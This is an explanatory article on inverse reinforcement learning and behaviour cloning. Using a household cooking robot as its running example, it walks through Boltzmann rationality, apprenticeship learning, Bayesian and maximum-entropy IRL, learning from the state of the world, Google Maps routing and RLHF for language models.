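# Learning what people want by watching them, before an AI system acts

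## What it means to learn by watching before acting

An AI system that learns by watching before acting first observes how a person behaves, then acts on its own using what it has learned. Engineers use this approach when they cannot specify the system's goals in advance. One branch, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), infers a person's goals from their behaviour. Another, behaviour cloning, trains a system to predict and reproduce the person's actions without inferring any goal.

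Suppose a household robot stands in a kitchen for a month. Every evening it records which pan the cook uses, when they turn down the heat, and how much salt they add. It doesn't touch anything or ask questions, and the cook makes dinner as if it weren't there. After the month ends, the cook goes out and the robot makes dinner alone.

The month is the learning phase, and everything after it is the deployment phase. During the learning phase, a wrong idea about the cook does no harm, because the robot doesn't act on it. But if the robot has wrongly inferred that the cook likes onions black, it will burn them in the deployment phase, when nobody is there to catch the mistake. The cook's actions also shaped which situations came up during the month. If no pan caught fire, the robot has no record of what the cook does about a fire, and it may meet its first one while working alone. Researchers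 use the term "distribution shift" for such a difference between the situations in training and those in deployment.

### Situations, actions and rewards

The usual mathematics for both phases is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of someone making one choice after another while the surroundings change, partly by chance. In the version that Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out, it has five parts:

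- S, the set of situations, which the literature calls states. One situation s might be: onions in the pan, heat high, edges browning.
- A, the set of actions. Here an action a could be stirring, lowering the heat or waiting.
- T(s′ | s, a), the probability that situation s′ comes next if the person takes action a in situation s. Waiting on high heat will probably burn the onions, though not certainly.
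- R(s, a), the reward function, which gives a number for how much the person values taking action a in situation s.
- γ, the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they are. With γ = 0.9, a dinner worth 10 points that lies three steps ahead counts for 10 × 0.9³ now, or about 7.3.

A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the action to take in each situation, or the probability of each action. Its value is the total discounted reward that someone following it can expect:

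V(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s and then acting as well as possible afterward. R and Q can differ greatly. Few people enjoy chopping onions, so R for chopping may be negative, but its Q is high because dinner depends on it. An observer sees people do things with a high Q, and has to reason back from the consequences to find out what they value.

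In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system is given the rewards and looks for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes a Markov decision process (MDP) with the reward function missing, plus a set of demonstrations, and returns a reward function that best explains them. Each demonstration is a recorded sequence of situations and actions (s₀, a₀), (s₁, a₁) and so on. Arora and Doshi's formal definition assumes that the observer sees every situation and action perfectly. That assumption fails in a kitchen, where the robot's camera can record the cook adding salt but not that the sauce tasted flat a second earlier.

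Scoring what the robot has learned is difficult, and Arora and Doshi consider several ways to do it. Comparing the inferred rewards with the true ones doesn't help much, because doubling every reward, or adding 5 to each, leaves the best policy unchanged. Counting the situations in which the robot would act differently from the cook is also flawed, because a robot that copies the cook in everything except turning off the gas at the end would get a nearly perfect score. They conclude that one should measure how far the value of the learned policy differs from the value of the person's own policy, using the true reward function for both.

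A closely related measure, regret, is the value lost by following a given policy instead of the best one for the true reward function. It agrees with Arora and Doshi's measure if the person acts optimally. But a robot that perfectly copies a mediocre cook scores zero on their measure and still has regret. Calculating either measure requires the true reward function, which researchers have in a simulation but not for a real cook.

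### The model of the person

One evening the onions burn. The robot has a complete recording, but that alone doesn't settle what it should infer. If the cook always does what they think is best, then the cook likes burnt onions. If a phone call distracted the cook, the burnt onions are hardly evidence of what the cook likes. To infer goals from actions, the robot's designers have to assume some link between what the cook values and what the cook does. This assumption is the model of the person, and IRL requires one. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) describes an IRL algorithm as inverting such a model, which means the algorithm starts from behaviour and uses the model to work back to the rewards behind it.

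The most common choice is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

P(a | s) is the probability that the person takes action a in situation s. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". To get the probabilities, one computes exp(β Q(s, a)) for every available action and divides each result by their sum. The parameter β, zero or larger, measures how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β goes to infinity they always pick the best action.

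Suppose stirring the onions is worth 2 to the cook and leaving them is worth 1. Under the formula, the cook stirs 73% of the time when β = 1 and more than 99% of the time when β = 5.

The robot can also reason backwards, from what the cook does to what the cook likes. At the start, it considers it equally likely that the cook likes soft onions (stirring is worth 2, leaving them 1) or burnt ones (stirring 1, leaving them 2). When the robot sees the cook leave the onions, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favour of "likes them burnt" by exp(β). The same recording therefore gives odds of 2.7 to 1 if the designers assumed β = 1, about 148 to 1 if they assumed β = 5, and even odds if they assumed β = 0. Five burnt pans at β = 1 provide as much evidence as one at β = 5. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* brought this kind of calculation into IRL, with a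 probability distribution over whole reward functions in place of two hypotheses.

The robot also cannot estimate β and the Q values together from the recordings, because doubling every Q and halving β produces exactly the same predictions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that estimating β therefore requires calibrating against a reward function known in advance.

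*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) traces the exponential Boltzmann formula to work by Luce in 1959, and later writers have derived it in several ways. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) start from a person who settles for options that fall short of the best by some average amount. The formula follows if one assumes as little else as possible about the person, which formally means taking the distribution with the highest entropy. A larger average shortfall gives a lower β.

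Economists derive the same formula from a different assumption, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the economists' model, the person always takes the best action, but partly for momentary reasons that the observer can't see. If those hidden reasons follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the person's choices look random to the observer and follow the formula with 1/σ in place of β, where σ measures how much the hidden reasons vary.

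These are quite different stories about the cook. Say the saltiness of the soup varies from evening to evening. On the first story the cook is making mistakes, and a good robot would salt the soup evenly. On the second the cook had a reason each time, perhaps a guest who avoids salt, and the evenly salting robot gets it wrong. For one-off choices the two stories give identical probabilities, so no number of recordings will tell them apart. (Over sequences of choices they can differ, since the economists' version of Q also counts the value of acting on hidden reasons later.)

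*Human irrationality* (2021) calls the Boltzmann model the most popular stochastic model in reward inference, but *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that accurately inferring people's values requires richer models of how they fall short of rationality. For example, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* stresses that Boltzmann rationality does not model learning. A cook's judgement changes over a month of working out how to make risotto, but the model would treat the early mistakes as random slips around a settled judgement. Researchers call this kind of mismatch between the assumed model and the real person misspecification.

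### Watching, teaching, rating and interacting

People reveal what they want in many ways, and the Boltzmann formula fits most of them. To apply it, Jeon and colleagues ask which options the person was choosing among and which robot behaviour each option corresponds to. The answers show how much the sources of evidence differ.

In passive observation, the system watches without acting, asking questions or influencing what the person does. If a robot watches a cook this way, the options are all the things the cook could have done. No one has listed them, so the designers have to guess, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can spoil the inference. A cook who never uses saffron may dislike it, or may have none in the house. The robot can't leave a jar on the counter to find out, because that would be an intervention. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf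 and Dimitrakakis, 2011) works in this setting. Its observer is not assumed to have any influence over the person's surroundings, so it has no experiments to design.

Deliberate teaching can look the same on camera as ordinary cooking. A cook who knows that the robot is learning may slow down, or hold the pan up to the lens. Recorded behaviour counts as a demonstration in both cases, though much of the IRL literature is written with teaching in mind. Jeon and colleagues, for example, describe a person who has been asked to show the best behaviour. Holding up the pan helps the robot learn but doesn't help make dinner, so a robot that assumes the cook is only trying to make dinner will misread the gesture. A robot that assumes the cook is teaching will instead find meaning in habits that have none.

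Ratings and comparisons are the usual evidence in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method widely used to train chatbots. A person sees two outputs and picks the better one, and the system fits a reward function to many such picks. There are only two options and both are on the screen, so the probability of choosing the first is

exp(β r₁) / (exp(β r₁) + exp(β r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two outputs. The common version of this model leaves β out, which amounts to setting it to 1 for everybody. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes letting it vary from one comparison to the next, so that picks likely to reflect a bias count for less.

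A comparison leaves less room for misreading than a demonstration, but it can also carry less information. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world in which a robot has to reach a goal and can cross or avoid a rug on the way. If a person compares two paths that both end at the goal, their choice reveals something about their preferences regarding the rug but nothing about how much they value the goal. Demonstrating a path reveals something about both, because the person could also have chosen a path that never reached the goal.

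The last kind of evidence comes from interaction, where the system acts while it is still learning and the person responds. The cook might push the robot's arm away from the salt, or switch the robot off. Jeon and colleagues treat switching off as another comparison, in which the cook preferred the robot stopping there to whatever it was about to do next. The system can learn a lot about disasters this way. A robot that only watches gets none of this evidence, even after a month, because it does nothing the cook could stop.

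### Where the problem came from

Economists inferred preferences from behaviour long before anyone proposed doing it with robots. In 1938 Paul Samuelson founded the theory of revealed preference, which infers people's preferences from their purchases. If a shopper could have afforded either of two baskets and bought the first, their choice reveals that they prefer it. According to AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), the main difference between work on eliciting preferences and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is that the former typically deals with single decisions, while IRL deals with long sequences of them, in which an early choice makes sense only in light of a later one.

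Control engineers came to the problem separately. According to Rawat and Rust, inverse optimal control began with Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 under what conditions a given linear control system minimises some cost function. In 1987, Rust extended Daniel McFadden's 1973 econometric model of single choices to sequences of choices, and arrived at the formula that AI researchers later called Boltzmann rationality.

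The computer scientist Stuart Russell stated the AI version in 1998. The task is to find the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time and its sensory inputs, and a model of its physical environment. One of Russell's motives was scientific, because models of what humans and animals want are hard to write by hand. Another, as Arora and Doshi recount, was that a reward function carries over to changed surroundings better than a policy does. For example, a new stove can make the cook's exact timings useless, but the cook will still want the onions soft.

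Two years later Andrew Ng and Russell published the first algorithms, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, which in Boltzmann terms means an infinite β. Two of their three algorithms also assumed that the person's whole policy was known; the third worked from a finite set of recordings. Even under these generous assumptions, many different reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, so it fits the cook and every other cook equally well. Ng and Russell therefore preferred reward functions under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible. They offered this as a natural heuristic, and it doesn't show that the chosen function is what the person values. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis later objected that the method needs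 a good estimate of the person's policy, which is hard to get for situations the person seldom enters.

Researchers still disagree about whether a robot that has watched a cook for a month should then take over the kitchen. Some would have the robot infer the cook's goal and pursue it because, as Russell argues, the goal stays the same when the stove changes. Others would have it copy what the cook does without inferring goals. A third group argues that no amount of watching can determine what the cook wants unless the designers add assumptions that don't come from the cook's behaviour. A fourth group thinks watching and acting shouldn't be separate phases, and that the robot should keep learning about the cook while it cooks.

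## The case for inferring goals from behaviour

The main argument for inferring a reward function, made by Russell, is that the function stays useful when circumstances change. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". They described this as a presupposition of the whole field of reinforcement learning and didn't try to prove it. In their example, a car that replays an expert's steering movements on a motorway won't get far, because the traffic is different every time. A car that has learned how the driver weighs speed against safe distances and lane changes can plan for traffic the driver never met.

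A reward function can also be much shorter than a policy. The best turn at a junction depends on where the driver is going, so a complete policy for a road network needs separate instructions for every destination. What the driver dislikes about a road, such as its hills or surface, stays the same wherever the trip ends. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) compares the sizes of the two. With S road segments and A possible turns at each, the number of entries is on the order of S × A for a table of rewards and S² × A for a table of policies. For a town with 1,000 segments and three turns at each, that is about 3,000 entries compared with 3 million. Google's engineers can compute each segment's reward once, store the results, and run a fast route search whenever someone asks for directions.

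Engineers have used the same idea for a four-legged robot. They learned a cost function (a reward function with the sign reversed) from expert demonstrations, and the robot used it to plan its footsteps. According to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018), learning the cost function let the footstep planning carry over to different terrain.

Economists rely on this property to predict how people will respond to taxes that no government has tried. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied so little that a model that only summarised what Danes do under it couldn't predict the effects of a lower one. As Rawat and Rust recount, Gillingham and colleagues (2022) inferred car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then simulated the car market under other rates. In the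 simulations, a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol left most citizens better off, raised more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

Stuart Russell also argues that evidence is plentiful, because most of what people have written or filmed shows somebody doing something and other people reacting to it. A machine could go through all of it. A novel in which guests push away their burnt onions is evidence about what guests want. These records also include rare events such as kitchen fires, which a system probably wouldn't see in a month of watching one kitchen. But the classic IRL algorithms can't take a novel as input, because they need each situation and action in a form that a program can compare with the alternatives, and a story rarely lists what its characters could have done instead.

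### Which rewards fit the behaviour

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell started by working out which reward functions would make the observed policy the best available one. They let the reward depend only on the situation. The person's action π(s) is then optimal if it leads, on average, to situations at least as valuable as any other action would:

Σ T(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′), for every situation s and action a

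The sums run over all possible next situations s′, and V is the value of following the observed policy. The lecture slides for Oh's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derive this condition from the definition of an optimal policy. The immediate reward R(s) cancels because it is the same on both sides, but R still affects the condition through V.

Suppose a kitchen has only two situations, soft onions and burnt onions. Stirring always leads to soft onions and leaving them always leads to burnt ones, and the cook always stirs. The condition then says that soft onions must be at least as valuable as burnt ones. Either way the cook stirs next and gets soft onions from then on, so the future is identical and the condition shrinks to

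R(soft) ≥ R(burnt)

Rewards of 5 and 2 satisfy this condition, and so do rewards of 0 and 0. Ng and Russell use their widest-margin rule to choose among the rewards that satisfy it, with the rewards confined to a fixed range. Because V is a linear function of R, linear programming, a standard technique, finds the answer efficiently. If the range runs from −1 to 1, the rule gives soft onions 1 and burnt onions −1.

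The method gives the same answer for a cook who can't stand burnt onions and for one who slightly prefers soft ones. That does no harm while the robot only has to decide whether to stir. But if it must choose between burning the onions and serving dinner an hour late, the size of the reward matters, and that comes from the range the designers picked. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis also point out that the margin is always zero if every action has an equally good alternative, as when a cook can stir either clockwise or anticlockwise.

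Ng and Russell also handled the more realistic case of a finite set of recordings. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, they replaced the full table of rewards with a weighted sum of features. A feature is a measurable property of a situation, such as how salty the soup is or how late dinner is. Most later methods build on this weighted sum.

### Matching the person's results

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, R(s) = w · φ(s), then the value of a policy is the same weighted sum applied to the policy's feature totals:

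value of π = w · μ(π), where μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γ φ(s₁) + γ² φ(s₂) + … ]

φ(s) lists the features of situation s, and w lists their weights. The vector μ(π) records how much of each feature the policy produces over time, with later amounts discounted. Abbeel and Ng noticed that this offers a way around the ambiguity of the reward. If the robot's dinners are on average as salty, as soft and as late as the cook's, then the robot earns the same value as the cook whatever the weights are. Near misses cost little. If the absolute values of the weights add up to no more than 1, and the robot's totals lie within a distance ε of the cook's, their values also differ by at most ε.

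Abbeel and Ng's algorithm reaches such a match in a loop:

1. Estimate the expert's feature totals from the recordings. Pick any policy to start with and calculate its totals.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is no more than ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, calculate its totals, and return to step 2.

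The loop produces a collection of policies. A designer can inspect them and choose one, or a program can pick one at random at the start of each run, using probabilities that make the average totals close to the expert's.

Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop ends after a limited number of rounds. They also proved how many recordings are enough for the result to come within ε of the expert's value with probability at least 1 − δ:

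m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

Here k is the number of features. The formula doesn't depend on the number of situations or the complexity of the expert's policy, a point emphasized in course slides from the University of Toronto. This supports the claim that rewards are compact to learn. The result can still be large. With ten features, γ = 0.9, an error of 1 on a value that can't exceed 10, and a 10% chance of failure, the formula gives about 10,600 dinners, or one every evening for 29 years.

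That is a worst-case bound, and Abbeel and Ng needed far less in practice. In a grid world of 128 by 128 squares, their method came close to the expert's performance after a few recordings, while three simpler methods that copied the expert's actions needed many more or never reached that level. They then drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, ranging from careful driving to hitting as many cars as possible. The algorithm worked from 15 features, such as the car's lane and the distance to the nearest car. After 30 rounds, its policies recognisably reproduced all five styles, including the dangerous ones.

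The weights were less reliable than the driving. In one style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars, hitting those in the way. The algorithm reproduced this closely, with a collision score of 0.054 against the driver's 0.060, but it gave collisions a small positive weight, as if the driver mildly enjoyed them. Abbeel and Ng say their method may never recover the true reward. The guarantee covers performance only on the road where the demonstration took place. A car using the same weights on a different road, where it could hit other cars without leaving its lane, might hit them on purpose. The transfer argument requires roughly correct weights, which matching feature totals doesn't ensure.

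### Odds on goals

Suppose a robot that uses Bayesian IRL considers two possible goals for the cook, an early dinner and a rich sauce, and starts out treating them as equally likely. Each evening, the cook makes either a quick sauce or a slow one. The quick sauce is worth 1 more than the slow one if the cook wants an early dinner, and 1 less if the cook wants a rich sauce.

As with the burnt onions, each quick sauce multiplies the odds that the person wants an early dinner by exp(β), and each slow sauce divides them by the same factor.

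| Assumed β | Quick sauces observed | Odds on "early dinner" | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 1 | 3 | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 1 | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 3 | 8,100 to 1 | 99.99% |

A robot that assumes β = 1 and watches three evenings ends up as confident as one that assumes β = 3 and watches one evening, so its confidence depends as much on the designers' assumption about the cook's reliability as on the number of evenings. If the cook's real β is 1, the cook makes the worse sauce on 27% of evenings, so a robot that assumes β = 3 and watches one evening has a 27% chance of being 95% sure of the wrong goal.

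With two goals, the robot can do this sum directly. A reward function with hundreds of weights has too many possible values to list, so researchers who followed Ramachandran and Amir usually draw samples. Brown's university lecture *Inverse RL and Reward Learning from Preferences* explains the standard procedure, Metropolis–Hastings sampling. The program starts from an arbitrary reward function and proposes a small random change. If the changed function explains the recordings and fits the prior assumptions better, the program adopts it. If it does worse, the program adopts it with a probability equal to the new function's posterior probability divided by the old one's. After many rounds, the program has spent time on each reward function in proportion to its probability. A robot can then check whether the same next action is best under all the plausible reward functions.

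Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis also treat β as unknown and draw a value for it along with each reward function. The recordings alone aren't enough to separate β from the scale of the rewards, so separating them depends partly on prior assumptions about which values are likely.

### Doing better than the person

A robot that has inferred the cook's goal can outperform the cook by the cook's own standard. At β = 1, the cook makes the better sauce on 73% of evenings. Once the robot has worked out which sauce is better, it can make that one every evening. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tested this with simulated agents that acted imperfectly and whose true rewards were known. Their method produced policies that easily surpassed the agents' own when measured by those rewards.

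The robot's consistency helps only if the cook's other choices were mistakes. It makes dinner worse if the cook had reasons the robot didn't know about, as with the unevenly salted soup.

Brown reports a much larger improvement with trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation (T-REX). It starts from recordings that someone has ranked from worst to best, and fits a reward function that gives the better recordings higher totals. A system trained on that reward by reinforcement learning may perform far better than anything in the recordings. In an Atari driving game, the best of 12 recordings scored 84 and T-REX scored 520. The ranking adds information that watching alone doesn't supply, since a system can learn more about good driving from two mediocre recordings if it knows which was better.

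A follow-up method, D-REX, produces its own ranking. It trains a copy of the demonstrator, makes the copy act at random some of the time, and ranks the results on the assumption that more randomness means worse play. Brown reports that D-REX consistently beat both the best demonstration and behaviour cloning. It needs a demonstrator who is clearly better than chance, and somewhere to run the bad copies. A game simulator is fine for that, but a robot in a kitchen would have to cook badly on purpose, which is no longer passive observation. Brown also warns that T-REX returns a single best guess at the reward, with no alternatives to compare it against, so the guess can be based on coincidences in the recordings.

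### Maximum entropy and adversarial methods

Many different policies can produce the same feature totals, and Abbeel and Ng had no principled way to choose between them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed choosing the probability distribution over paths that matches the totals and is otherwise as even-handed as possible. In worlds without chance events, this leads to

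P(path) = exp(θ · f) / Z

where f lists the path's feature totals, θ lists the weights, and Z is the sum of exp(θ · f) over all paths. Two routes with equal rewards have equal probabilities, and better routes are exponentially more likely.

Ziebart and colleagues' model applies the Boltzmann formula to whole paths, so its predictions can differ from those of a model that applies the formula at each junction. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B. The first leaves the junction on the left, and the other two leave it together on the right and split later. A model that applies the formula at each junction, using the value of the best route beyond it, gives left and right 50% each, so the two routes on the right get 25% each. Ziebart and colleagues' model gives each route a third. If real drivers spread themselves evenly over the three routes, two thirds of them will turn right,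 and a system using the junction-by-junction model will wrongly infer that the roads on the right are better.

To fit the weights, the program repeats three steps. First, it works backwards from the destination, adding up the exponentiated rewards of the routes that lead there from each junction, to get the probability of each turn. Then it works forwards from the start to calculate how often a driver with those probabilities would use each road. Finally, it compares this driver's feature totals with those in the recordings and adjusts the weights. If real drivers make two left turns per trip on average and the model predicts three, the program lowers the weight on left turns. When the totals agree, the program stops, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies. In worlds without chance events, the program can't get stuck on weights that are only locally best.

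Z is hard to compute for larger problems. A program can sum over the sensible routes through a city, but not over every way a robot arm might move. Each change in the weights also means solving the planning problem again. Guided cost learning, which Finn and colleagues published in 2016, estimates Z from sample movements produced by the current policy. It alternates a few updates to the reward with a few updates to the policy, so it never has to solve the whole planning problem at once.

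Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon published in the same year, sets two neural networks against each other. One learns to distinguish the person's behaviour from the machine's, and the other learns behaviour that the first can't distinguish. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* gives a general formula for IRL as such a contest:

min over π, max over r: J(person, r) − J(π, r)

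One player looks for a reward function r under which the person's policy earns a much higher value, J, than the machine's, and the other changes the machine's policy to close the gap. Abbeel and Ng's loop has the same structure. GAIL can handle large problems, but its training can be unstable, and its main product is a policy. Once the machine copies the person perfectly, GAIL's discriminator can't tell them apart, so it no longer provides a useful reward function for a new setting, such as another kitchen.

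### Inferring preferences from what people leave behind

A robot can learn something about what people want without seeing anyone do anything. *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (Lindner and Shah, 2021), an article for general readers, describes walking into a room that contains an elaborate house of cards. Visitors will step carefully even if they have never seen one before. A house of cards doesn't form by chance, so somebody put a lot of effort into building it and probably cares about the result.

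*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) turned this reasoning into an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). In its main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase on the shortest path. The robot has no recordings of Alice and knows only that she has been moving around the room for some time and that the vase is intact.

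For each candidate reward function, RLSP adds up the probabilities of all the action sequences Alice could have taken that end with the room as the robot finds it, assuming that she is Boltzmann-rational. It then adjusts the reward function to maximize this sum. The robot adds the inferred reward to the one for its task and plans for both.

To see why an intact vase counts as evidence, suppose Alice would break it on 10% of days if she didn't care about it, and never if she did. If she doesn't care, the chance that it survives 30 days is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If both possibilities were equally likely at the start, the odds that she cares are about 24 to 1 after the vase has survived 30 days. The carpet would look the same whatever Alice thinks of it, so the robot can't learn from its condition whether she cares about it.

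Shah and colleagues compared RLSP with two simpler rules in small grid worlds. One penalised any departure from the room's initial condition, and the other penalised making situations unreachable. Both rules also saved the vase, but they failed where Alice would have welcomed a change. In one world, the robot had no instructions and found two apples in a basket near some apple trees. With RLSP, it inferred that Alice wanted apples and kept picking them, but under the simpler rules it picked none. In another, a toy train would stop without a fresh battery. The robot using RLSP delivered the battery even when its instructions didn't mention the train, while the simpler rules counted using a battery as damage.

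The battery world also shows how little we can infer about someone's goals from a single snapshot. One battery was gone and the train was running. Alice would have left the room in nearly the same condition whether she wanted the train to run or disliked batteries, so RLSP inferred both.

When Alice would never have gone near a vase, its survival was no evidence that she cared about it, so a robot using RLSP broke it on the way to a different door. The robot did better when it knew less about where Alice had started, because it then had to consider routes that passed the vase, and it inferred that she had avoided breaking it. The inference also depends on how long the robot assumes Alice was there. Picking two apples in a few minutes suggests that she likes apples, but picking two in a whole day suggests that she hardly cares. RLSP would also fail to recognise that people value some things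 their actions didn't bring about. Shah and colleagues give the example of the oxygen in the air.

The original algorithm works only in worlds small enough for it to list every possible past, and it requires a model of how the world behaves. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021), the research paper behind the article, replaces the complete list with samples. One neural network estimates which action came last, and another estimates the situation before it. The program alternates between them to run a simulation backwards. It trains both networks without any human input.

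The new version learned roughly how to balance from a single snapshot of a simulated cheetah balancing on its front leg, although the head sometimes touched the ground. By contrast, Lindner and Shah note that it took 750 human comparisons to teach a simulated cheetah to run. The test was easier than it sounds because the snapshot included speeds as well as positions. The snapshot also came from a simulated cheetah with the same body as the learner, whereas a household robot has to learn from traces left by people.

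### From taxis to Google Maps

In 2010, Abbeel and colleagues published work on radio-controlled helicopters that performed aerobatics after learning from an expert pilot. This is a well-known success for learning from demonstrations, but it offers little support for inferring goals. As Osa and colleagues describe it, the system learned the desired flight paths from the demonstrations by supervised learning rather than by inferring a reward function.

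Taxi routes provide a better early test. Ziebart and colleagues used GPS to track 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles. They described each road by features such as its type, speed and number of lanes, and counted the turns. After fitting their maximum entropy model to a fifth of the usable trips, they used it to predict the routes of 7,403 others from their start and end points. Its prediction covered at least 90% of the actual distance on 53% of trips. The junction-by-junction Boltzmann model did so on 51%, and the figure for choosing the fastest route was 43%. Inferring preferences therefore gained about ten percentage points over assuming that drivers only want to save time, and either model of the driver produced most of that gain.

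Google's researchers scaled the approach to a road network with 200 million segments. They trained on 110 million trips, and the largest reward function had 360 million adjustable numbers. In August 2026, Rawat and Rust still described this work as the largest published use of IRL in the real world. The method, receding horizon inverse planning, assumes that a driver weighs all the options for the next few road segments and takes the route that looks best beyond them. Looking ten steps ahead gave the most accurate routes, and training was 70% faster than with maximum entropy IRL.

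The headline result is an increase in accuracy of 15.9% for driving and 24.1% for two-wheelers such as mopeds. These are relative increases, and a route counts as accurate only if it matches the traveller's route exactly. Worldwide, the share of exact matches for driving rose from about 43% to 50%. Results from nine test cities show where the gains came from:

| Route planner | Driving, exact matches | Two-wheelers, exact matches |
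|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Fastest route, with hand-set penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| IRL, linear weights on road features | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| IRL, neural network on road features | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| IRL, neural network plus a separate weight for every segment | 50.3% | 55.6% |

About half of the improvement over the hand-set penalties came from giving each road segment its own weight. Those weights apply to any destination, consistent with the transfer argument, but they don't cover roads that open later. Reward functions trained in one region also did worse in others.

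Some of the weights correct errors in the map instead of describing preferences. In Nottingham, Google's map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate that was never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the system learned a large positive reward for that segment, which cancelled out the error. This improved the recommended routes, but someone who read the reward function literally would wrongly conclude that drivers in Nottingham especially like that road.

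The trips also fall short of passive observation because the people taking them were using Google Maps navigation, which had already suggested a route. A driver who follows a mediocre suggestion out of habit produces the same recording as one who prefers it. In deployment, the system only recommends routes, so a driver who dislikes one can ignore it. Its success shows that inferred rewards can improve a product at very large scale, but it doesn't test handing control to the system.

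### Language models

Language models are now the largest potential application. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (Cai, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) already solves an IRL problem, since it infers a hidden reward function from people's choices between texts. If that description is right, most chatbots are trained partly on inferred rewards.

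Cai and colleagues think standard RLHF wastes evidence. It learns only how much better one text is than another, and it assigns the reward to the finished text. In their method, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). The model estimates each token's reward as a normal distribution, whose spread represents how uncertain the reward is.

Training aims to make the tokens in the example texts more probable, keep the reward estimates close to a prior distribution, and keep rewards and values consistent. Consistent here means that the value of choosing a token, minus the discounted value of the next choice, should be close to the reward for that token. A variant for pairs of texts also makes the tokens of the rejected text less probable.

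Cai and colleagues report that this outperformed the usual comparison-based reward model, in modelling rewards and in the subsequent reinforcement learning. It also outperformed direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. These results support a richer account of the reward. They don't show that a model can learn people's goals by passively reading, because the training data were chosen example texts and comparisons people had made for the purpose.

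The first of the three aims, making the example tokens more probable, is identical to supervised fine-tuning, in which a language model learns to reproduce the examples. Only the other two aims involve a reward, so even this form of IRL is trained partly by copying.

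## The case for copying behaviour without inferring goals

Every method in the previous section needs an assumption about how people's values lead to their actions. Behaviour cloning needs no such assumption, so the robot's designers don't have to choose a β or list what the cook might care about.

Osa and colleagues describe the procedure. Engineers record demonstrations, choose a form for the policy (often a neural network), choose a measure of how well it matches the recordings, and adjust it until the match is as good as they can get. A common measure is the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to each recorded action:

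maximise over π: Σ log π(a | s), summed over all recorded pairs of situation s and action a

Suppose the recordings contain 100 moments when the onions were browning, and the cook stirred at 73 of them. If the robot stirs with probability p, its score is 73 log p + 27 log(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.73. A robot that always stirred would score minus infinity, because it would give zero probability to not stirring, which is what the cook did at the other 27 moments.

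The result is a set of probabilities for actions. They don't represent why the cook left the onions alone 27 times, or whether that was a mistake. Leaving out goals avoids the risk of inferring a wrong one, but if the cook salts the soup less for certain guests, a robot that can't see the guests will use less salt on the wrong evenings.

An early success was ALVINN, a self-driving vehicle from Carnegie Mellon University, which Dean Pomerleau described in 1988. Its neural network had only five units between the camera image and the steering output, yet Osa and colleagues credit it with driving across North America. (Small steering errors could also take such a vehicle into situations that no driver had demonstrated.)

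### Language models as copies of recorded behaviour

The largest case of behaviour cloning is the pretraining of language models. The model learns to predict each token in a huge amount of text from the text before it. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, point out that this is a special case of the formula above, where the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token.

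Pretraining is also close to pure passive observation, because the model learns from text without interacting with the writers, most of whom weren't writing for it. But the text leaves out most of each writer's situation, such as the failed attempts that came before a posted recipe.

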